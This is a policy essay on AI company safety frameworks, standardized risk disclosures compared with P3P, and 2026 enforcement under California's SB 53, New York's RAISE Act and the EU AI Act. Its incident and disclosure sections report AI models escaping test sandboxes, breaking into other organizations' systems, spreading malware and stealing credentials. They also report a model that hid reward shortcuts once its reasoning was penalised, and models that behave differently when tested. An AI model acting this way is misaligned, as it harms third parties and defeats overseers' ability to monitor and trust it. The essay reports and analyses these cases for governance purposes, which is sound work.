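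Critics reply that a promise doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), from the anonymous campaigning website The AI Downside, objects that each company sets its thresholds, runs the tests, grades its own compliance and can revise the rules at will. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

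That impression was fairly reasonable, because the 2025 version began by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic meant the promise to depend on its competitors, it could have put the condition in the same sentence. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, weighs Anthropic's honesty in the rewrite about what one company can do against the risk that other companies will now weaken their own commitments.

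A revisable promise can still restrain a company while it is in force. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on Astra and slowed the model's development because it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities. Its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. These costly steps are evidence against the view that the thresholds are empty. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had a good reason to do this, because its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, but the new rules could turn out stricter or looser.

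### Counting and scoring the texts

All twelve policies in METR's count describe how the company will update them, but only nine specify how often the company will test its models, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven cover how testers will bring out a model's full abilities. Cohere's and xAI's policies include none of these last three elements.

A count like this shows what a company's framework leaves out, but not how demanding the included parts are. METR made its count before Anthropic rewrote its framework. METR would probably still count Anthropic as having halting conditions today, although they now apply in far fewer situations.

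*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses a stricter standard, with 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of about 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from every framework would have scored only 52%. Companies generally did not set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate or specify which capabilities would make them pause development. METR's list of eight companies with halting conditions is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because some of those conditions may be too vague to apply. The scores may also be harsh, since older industries have much better data on how often things go wrong.

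A newer assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reviews only that company's framework. It finds the April 2026 version an improvement overall, particularly because of its new tracked levels and stricter security standard. But it calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

### How loose should the terms be?

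Companies have good reason to leave some terms loose while the science is still developing. A company that fixes its tests in advance may find a year later that they miss a new danger, or that every model passes them. Anthropic says predefined tests can also be too cautious, and that it found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid".

Precision can also narrow a framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific threats that are plausible, measurable, and meet several other conditions. Stricter definitions would make that problem worse, because a danger nobody knows how to measure would still have no threshold.

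But a company can commit to what happens after testing even if it doesn't yet know which tests it will use. It could let its evaluators choose their methods and still promise to withhold a model until a named outside reviewer found the safety argument convincing. Anthropic already makes precise promises about procedure. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, disclose each redaction, and show the full report to at least 200 employees. It has also set a specific goal for testing its safeguards, which is to find as many serious ways around its biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, although Anthropic was again assessing its own work.

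Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, calls for government agencies to publish common danger levels, and the safeguards for each, within six months. That deadline is short, given that Anthropic has revised its definition of a single threshold three times this year.

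If immature science is the obstacle, we should expect companies to make their thresholds and safeguards more specific as they learn more. If cost is the obstacle, we should expect them to loosen their promises as their models approach the thresholds. Anthropic has so far done some of both. It defined its automated research threshold more precisely, but it also made its promise to delay conditional less than nine months before announcing that it had crossed that threshold.

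## Are standardized AI risk disclosures repeating P3P's problems?

Outsiders usually learn whether a model has crossed a danger threshold from a document written by the company that built it. P3P also relied on self-description, and a third of the compact policies in the largest study contained errors. AI disclosures share some of P3P's weaknesses, but most of them are prose for people to read, and no major AI platform appears to block a model automatically because of its safety disclosures. AI companies therefore have less reason to publish nonsense than websites did under Internet Explorer's cookie filter, but also less reason to publish anything at all.

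### Six formats

A system card has no compulsory layout. The developer chooses the headings, the tests and the level of detail.

Two official formats for AI disclosures have fixed questions. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers details such as a model's size, training data, computing power and energy use. Companies keep the form for regulators and give parts of it to businesses that build on the model, but they don't have to publish it. They send the results of tests for severe risks to the EU's AI Office in a separate report. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a questionnaire for companies that follow the Hiroshima code, voluntary guidelines the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. Companies describe how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers.

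In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard with 28 criteria for reporting how a model performed on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies, and supplied a three-page template. The criteria assess how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is.

The other two formats are machine-readable. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, developers can put labeled fields at the top of a model card to specify the model's license, languages and training datasets. An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, and is adapted from the inventories that software companies keep of the components in their products.

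| Format | Who fills it in | What is fixed | Who checks it | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Usually nothing | Outside testers, for some results | Customers, researchers and journalists |
| EU Model Documentation Form | The developer | Questions about the model and its training | The AI Office, if it requests the form | Regulators and businesses building on the model |
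| OECD questionnaire | The developer | Questions about managing risk | Nobody audits the answers | Anyone who reads them |
| STREAM | The developer | 28 reporting criteria | Researchers who choose to | Readers of system cards |
| Model-card metadata | Whoever uploads the model | Field names, such as license | Software checks the formatting | Search filters and other tools |
| AI bill of materials | The developer, or software working from the model's web page | Name, version and other identifying fields | Software checks the formatting | Security and compliance staff |

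The first four are at most standardized prose. A program can confirm that a company wrote something under a risk heading, but the heading doesn't give the program a defined value to act on.

### Can the formats express what matters?

Critics complained that P3P's vocabulary was both too complicated and too crude. The AI disclosure formats have a similar problem. Short fields work well for a license or a version number but poorly for a judgment about danger. Prose can express nearly anything, but it's hard to compare across companies.

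Standard headings don't necessarily solve this. Cranor describes an earlier attempt to improve privacy policies with a one-page summary that had fixed headings but let companies decide what to write under each. Companies liked the flexibility, but in her group's tests, people didn't know where to look for particular facts and couldn't tell when the summary had left something out. The OECD questionnaire carries the same risk, and system cards don't even have fixed headings.

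Cranor also gives a reason to collect more detail than readers currently want. Software can hide unneeded fields, but it can't recover information that the company never recorded. P3P's designers included a category for a user's precise location before websites commonly requested it, and ten years later it had become useful.

Today's AI risk disclosures could, for example, add a field for the influence of other AI models. Developers often train a model on text or ratings that another model produced, so the new model may inherit some of the other model's behavior. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, rarely disclose this influence in a standardized way.

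### One virology score

A fixed field in a disclosure can leave out a lot of information. One example is the score in OpenAI's report on its o3 model for the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the earlier o1 model both scored 59%.

SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. In SecureBio's tests of that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). Reed and colleagues suggest that the other version may have been too easy to separate the two models.

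Guessing also works much better on the easier version. If a question has five options and one correct answer, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If any combination of one or more options could be correct, there are 31 possible answers, and a random guess is right about 3% of the time.

If a machine-readable disclosure recorded only the model, the test and the score, the entry for o3 would read "o3, Virology Capabilities Test, 59%". That entry would be true and correctly formatted, but a program comparing it with the entry for o1 would find no improvement, even though o3 did about a quarter better on the harder version of the test.

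| Information | In the short entry? | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, test and score | Yes | They identify the result |
| Answer format | No | 59% and 44% are scores on different versions |
| Human experts' score | No | It shows whether the model's score is high |
| Number of runs and margin of error | No | A small difference may be luck |
| Prompts, tools and active safeguards | No | A low score may mean the model refused to answer, not that it didn't know |
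| Result that would change the company's conclusion | No | Otherwise any score can seem reassuring |

The experts took the harder version, so their score is comparable with 44% but not with 59%. A program that lacked this information would exaggerate the model's lead over people.

OpenAI's written report specified the answer format, which the short entry would leave out. The report didn't explain how the format might affect the result, but SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method.

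STREAM covers all the missing information in the table, so a longer form could include it. But a company could still write "standard methods" for how it prompted the model and "below threshold" for the conclusion. Both answers would be valid but wouldn't tell the reader much. P3P's retention token BUS had the same defect, because it pointed to timetables that companies often hadn't written.

### Can an outsider spot an empty or false entry?

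Empty entries are fairly easy to find. Reed and colleagues compared STREAM with three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that already disclosed a lot. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven. No company gave an example question, fully described how its testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified a result that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

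One of the important omissions was that Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, because they took the harder version of the test. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so this study can't show whether companies report better when they have a checklist.

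*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), the largest study of machine-readable disclosures, found much emptier records. The study started with nearly 3 million models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and used a free tool to generate a bill of materials from each model's page.

Every file contained all the fields the format required. Fewer than 17% had anything about technical limitations, and fewer than 10% had a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text.

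The tool also gave each file a completeness score out of 100, and no file scored below 46.6. A model could get nearly half marks with almost no safety information, because the tool awarded points for fields such as the model's name, version and web address. A buyer who used this score to screen models would mostly be checking that the documentation existed.

The researchers' software filled in the files and may have missed information that was on the page, so these results don't show that developers lied. The software found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because model cards often cover it. Still, these files followed their format's rules but contained very little, whereas faulty P3P policies often broke P3P's rules.

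Prose cards have large gaps too. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the cards of 26 code-capable models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, from data governance to labor. The average score was 1.77 out of 5, and 55% of the entries contained no evidence. The cards were weakest on social and labor questions.

A false entry is much harder to detect. To check a company's report that outside testers found no significant help with biological weapons, a reader would need to know how the testers evaluated the model and why the company chose its threshold for significant help. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) says companies almost never publish either. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside institutes evaluated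 the model, but Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment and outsiders could not repeat the safety tests.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, since publishing the details of a test for whether a model can help with biological weapons could be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive details to an independent body and publishing its statement about them.

In one case, AI companies have allowed outside scrutiny that had no equivalent under P3P. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish without their approval. METR's report left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers couldn't always tell where something was missing. The paper suggests that evaluators should state whether redactions affect their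 conclusions.

AI disclosures also face a problem that P3P never did, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A company could then honestly publish a wrong result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts this with software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. If the developer keeps the software's method secret, a court could fix the problem by ordering disclosure, but publishing more about a model's tests doesn't restore oversight if the model changes its behavior during them. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on one analyst's ratings of six cases. The hypothesis probably understates how much disclosure can still help, since outsiders who read the test records may notice that the model suspected it was being tested.

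### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most thorough comparison of how much companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company built its main model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it.

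Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct errors or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort each company put into answering.

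| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so readers couldn't tell how much of a good test score came from memorized answers.

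A high score doesn't mean a company is safe. IBM, for instance, missed the Seoul deadline for a frontier safety framework.

Much of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 may come from changes in the Index. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making some of them harder. They also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which all scored 32 or less. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The earlier rise is also hard to interpret, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and companies used them to publish new information.

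Participation is better evidence of a decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies may be disclosing more to governments and less to the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) says the report's two authors reviewed more than 150 documents and web pages about 13 providers. Private reports can be more detailed, but the public has to trust that someone reads them critically.

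### Does anyone turn a model away?

AI has no obvious equivalent of Internet Explorer's cookie filter. Each of the 97,940 models in Erfan and colleagues' study had more than 100 downloads, but the study's tool found no safety-risk assessment for over 90% of them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that a model's download count did not predict how complete its governance documentation was. The safety content of a model card depended more on who had built the model.

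Business customers may demand more information about a model before they build on it. In the Transparency Index, the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sold mainly to other businesses. But Amazon, which the researchers also classed as business-focused, scored much lower. Another company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for business-focused companies.

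Some large buyers and insurers presumably ask AI suppliers about risk before signing a contract. There is no good public count of how often they have refused a model because of the answers, so it's hard to say how much pressure these questions put on developers.

All five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index, including OpenAI and Anthropic, placed in the middle. Wan and colleagues think big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. So R, the reward from customers in the compliance condition, seems to be small for these companies.

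Software could reject models before anyone agrees on a machine-readable format, because AI can now read prose. For six companies in the Index, the researchers had an AI agent search for information alongside the human team. On average, the agent found information the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. People still had to discard irrelevant results, but the agent ran on Claude 4, which newer models have since surpassed. A buyer could now have an agent read every system card and reject models that lacked a particular test. Developers would then have a reason to write cards that passed the agent's check, much as websites once wrote compact policies that passed Internet Explorer's.

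### Companies that published bad news

The best evidence against pessimism about AI disclosure is that companies have published facts that make them look bad. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

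On September 9, Anthropic published a longer assessment that made the company look worse. The company had found a fourth intrusion, which its first search of about 141,000 test records had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, disregarding considerable evidence that the systems were real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed the potential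 for misbehavior this severe.

Some of this would probably have come out anyway. Anthropic had to notify the organizations its models had attacked, and OpenAI had disclosed a similar breakout nine days before Anthropic's first report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 on August 4. But nobody outside Anthropic was likely to force it to search 481 million records or correct its account of the models' motives. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 record and agreed to let METR investigate, with permission for employees to share confidential information.

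None of this came from filling in a standard form. Anthropic's system cards had described milder versions of the same behavior, but the company learned only later how serious it could be. A disclosure that a company completes once, on release day, can't include what the company learns six months later. Anthropic now plans a regular process for publishing findings that go beyond its system cards.

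On October 13, 2026, Google made another unflattering admission, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but this didn't show that it was taking fewer, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

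### Would they be as candid if it cost them?

Google's accident shows what can happen when training penalizes a model for disclosure. Companies differ from models, but Internet Explorer gave websites a similar incentive when it blocked some honest privacy policies and accepted made-up words in others.

A rule that automatically blocked any AI model with a bad test result could do the same. Suppose disclosing the result would keep a model off the market and cost its developer $100 million. If the developer hid the result, it would have a 10% chance of getting caught, and would then lose the $100 million and pay a fine. Hiding the result would cost it, on average, 10% of the combined loss and fine, so honesty would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $900 million. If disclosure instead cost the developer $2 million in bad publicity, a fine of just over $18 million would be enough.

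The company could also skip the test so that it had no result to hide. A rule that penalized only bad results would reward it for doing so. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion because it kept searching after publishing an embarrassing report. It might have searched less thoroughly if each new incident had triggered an automatic ban.

If a test shows that a model could help someone kill thousands of people, keeping it off the market matters more than encouraging candid reports. But the decision to block it shouldn't depend entirely on what the developer chooses to disclose. Volkswagen rigged its diesel cars to pass mandatory emissions tests, and it was caught because outsiders could measure the exhaust on the road. Regulators who want to block AI models based on test results will likewise need someone other than the developer to run or repeat the tests.

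Penalties for missing or unsupported entries would discourage candor less. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose such a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Researchers would publish the evidence for a safety claim if they safely could, and otherwise show it to confidential reviewers. If they couldn't do either, they could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or ready for release. A buyer or regulator could apply the same rule to system cards. A company could then meet the disclosure standard by reporting a bad result with good evidence, but not by writing only "below threshold".

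## Who can now penalize an AI company for breaking a safety promise?

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. New York will have much the same rule from January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to reduce the risks from their most capable models, whether or not they promised to. These laws make parts of the White House and Seoul commitments compulsory, such as publishing a framework and reporting on each new model. But neither California nor New York requires a company to hold back a dangerous model unless the company's own framework does.

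| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Nearly the same, with faster incident reports | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models |
| Who defines the terms | The company | The company, though a state office can add reporting rules | The EU in outline, with details in a Code of Practice |
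| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | One public allegation of a breach, no known fine | None possible yet | Requests for information, no formal investigation |

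### California makes companies follow their own rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards and its protection of model weights. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. A system card counts if it contains the required information.

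The company chooses the thresholds. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it doesn't specify how much of that risk is acceptable or which safeguards are good enough. The company must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it doesn't have to involve any.

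The company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish both four weeks later. A court might decide that the old published version still applied when the model was released, but nobody has tested this.

The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the framework required models at that level to have protections against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if the model could also act alone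 over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the report released with the model.

To settle the dispute, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI meant by its own sentence. The Midas Project argued that the company should have cleared up any doubt before the release. That seems fair, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to write clearly. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

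SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A company therefore might not have to report that its model broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in the summer of 2026.

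The most useful part of SB 53 may be its protection for whistleblowers. Evidence that a company broke its safety framework is usually inside the company, and the law bars developers from punishing safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, who alone can sue over them.

### New York followed, with smaller fines than planned

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had harsher penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's law. The rewrite also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first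 violation can cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

The governor's complaint about specificity is a little odd given the result. The new version borrows California's thresholds for revenue and computing power, which makes it clearer which companies are covered. But it also borrows California's language on frameworks, which lets the companies decide what counts as adequate safety, so that standard is no clearer than before.

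New York is stricter in other ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. They must also register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and disclose their main owners. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York could require more disclosure without passing another law. The office can also fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register, while the attorney general enforces the act's other requirements.

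### The EU sets the duty and can take a share of turnover

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, regardless of what the developers have promised. The European Commission describes the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as setting out how companies can demonstrate compliance, including through outside evaluations. A company that doesn't sign the code must meet the same legal duties some other way.

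Companies that use the Code still write their own frameworks and set their own risk tiers, but the Commission's AI Office, unlike California, can decide those tiers are inadequate. Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to demand information and access to models, and the Commission can impose fines. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

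The Commission began using these powers within weeks. On September 9, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked some leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic about hacks that summer. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

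On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission has not confirmed this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's report is credible, but as of December 6 the Commission had not opened a formal case.

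If the Commission opens a case, the companies have a serious defense, because the AI Act exempts research and the models escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. If those lawyers are right, the EU could fine a company for releasing a dangerous model but not for losing control of one in the laboratory. SB 53 has no such exemption, and it requires a company's framework to cover risks from models the company uses internally.

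The AI Office is also small. Earlier in the year, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. That may be enough to investigate two companies, since there are far fewer frontier developers than there were websites with faulty P3P policies.

### What each kind of law did for privacy

The rules on transparency reports in SB 53 and the RAISE Act work like California's 2013 disclosure law on Do Not Track. They give outsiders information, which helps only if somebody acts on it.

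A developer's duty to follow its own framework is closer to how the FTC policed privacy policies, except that a large developer can't avoid liability by publishing nothing. It can still write a framework that commits it to very little, which was also a problem with privacy policies.

Under both Global Privacy Control (GPC) and the EU's duty to reduce risk, the state decides what companies owe the public, but GPC is much more precise. A website either stops selling a visitor's data after receiving the GPC signal or it doesn't, and researchers can check at least part of this from outside. It takes judgment to decide whether a company has reduced the risk of a biological attack far enough, and most of the evidence is private.

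The EU's rule is vaguer than California's privacy law but allows much larger fines. Its enforcement is about as far along as GPC enforcement was just before California's first penalty.

### Would a fine make a company delay a release?

The compliance condition weighs the cost of keeping a promise against the expected penalty for breaking it and the other benefits of keeping it. We can use it to compare California's maximum fine with the EU's.

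Suppose a company's framework requires it to finish certain safeguards before releasing a new model, and finishing them would delay the release. The comparison uses these assumptions:

- The company earns $36 billion a year, or $3 billion a month.
- The new model would add 10% to its revenue, and half of that would be profit, so each month of delay costs it $150 million, or $5 million a day.
- Releasing the model early would clearly break both laws.
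- California would treat the release as one violation, and both governments would impose the maximum fine.
- Customers don't care, no stricter law is in prospect, and the company ignores legal fees and any damage the model might do.

California's maximum is then $1 million, and the EU's is 3% of $36 billion, or $1.08 billion.

| Length of delay | Cost to the company | Chance of a fine needed in California | Chance of a fine needed in the EU |
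|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $5 million | Even certainty isn't enough | 0.5% |
| One month | $150 million | Even certainty isn't enough | 14% |
| Six months | $900 million | Even certainty isn't enough | 83% |

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals the cost of delaying a model's release by about five hours. To match the cost of a month's delay, the state would need to find 150 separate violations and win the maximum fine for each. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If each day on the market counted as a separate violation, the fine would grow by $1 million a day, but the company would still gain $5 million a day from having released the model.

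The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter, but regulators rarely start with it. Avoiding a fine one-tenth as large, $108 million, wouldn't justify a month's delay even if the fine were certain. The company could also lower its chance of a fine by arguing that its safeguards were adequate, which the example doesn't account for.

Some of the other assumptions make the laws look weaker than they are. The Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, and losing those sales might cost more than the fine. A company that released a dangerous model early could also lose customers or provoke a tougher law. SB 53 doesn't replace other California laws, so the state can seek penalties under those too.

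Changing the revenue figures would make little difference to the comparison. A company one-tenth the size would lose $15 million from a month's delay, still 15 times California's maximum penalty. The EU's maximum would shrink in proportion to the company's turnover.

### Deception law reaches AI safety claims

California has already used other laws against an AI company. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The state's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly building and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the suit also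 accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims.

California has now brought a deception claim over AI safety, though no regulator ever brought one over a privacy policy in P3P format. It's too early to tell whether the claim will succeed. The suit also relies on public nuisance, a legal theory about harm to the community that doesn't require a broken promise. If California wins on that ground alone, the case won't establish much about the legal force of AI companies' statements.

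*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mostly describes OpenAI's conduct. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Johnson does not mention a claim under SB 53, which may mean the state saw a stronger case, or larger penalties, in its older laws.

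The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. In August, Bonta announced a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and in late September he served the company with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may well dispute this. But a regulator with a subpoena can ask a court for the rest, whereas the researchers who scored the White House commitments had only what the companies chose to publish.

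### Washington's voluntary framework

Congress has passed no equivalent of SB 53. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

That same month, the government restricted access to AI models without one. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed under government pressure to release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organizations. OpenAI said it didn't think this should become the long-term default, according to Stratfor, a geopolitical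 analysis company. That day, Anthropic said Commerce had cleared it to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations. Both Anthropic models were available again by July 1.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, made a similar case in October 2026. The argument is that a company can decline to show the government its model but now knows the government may block it afterward, so showing the model is about as voluntary as applying for a license.

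This seems right about the pressure on companies, but the arrangement lacks much of what normally makes licensing predictable. Rost rates US regulation of AI medical devices as strong on accountability, partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory meetings, and can recall a product. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August and declined to publish it. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, calling the process "almost vibes-based".

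Companies may go along with the order out of self-interest. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that industries often accept voluntary regulation for this reason, and suggests that the order may give power to both the companies and the White House. For instance, a company with good government contacts might get its model cleared sooner than a rival.

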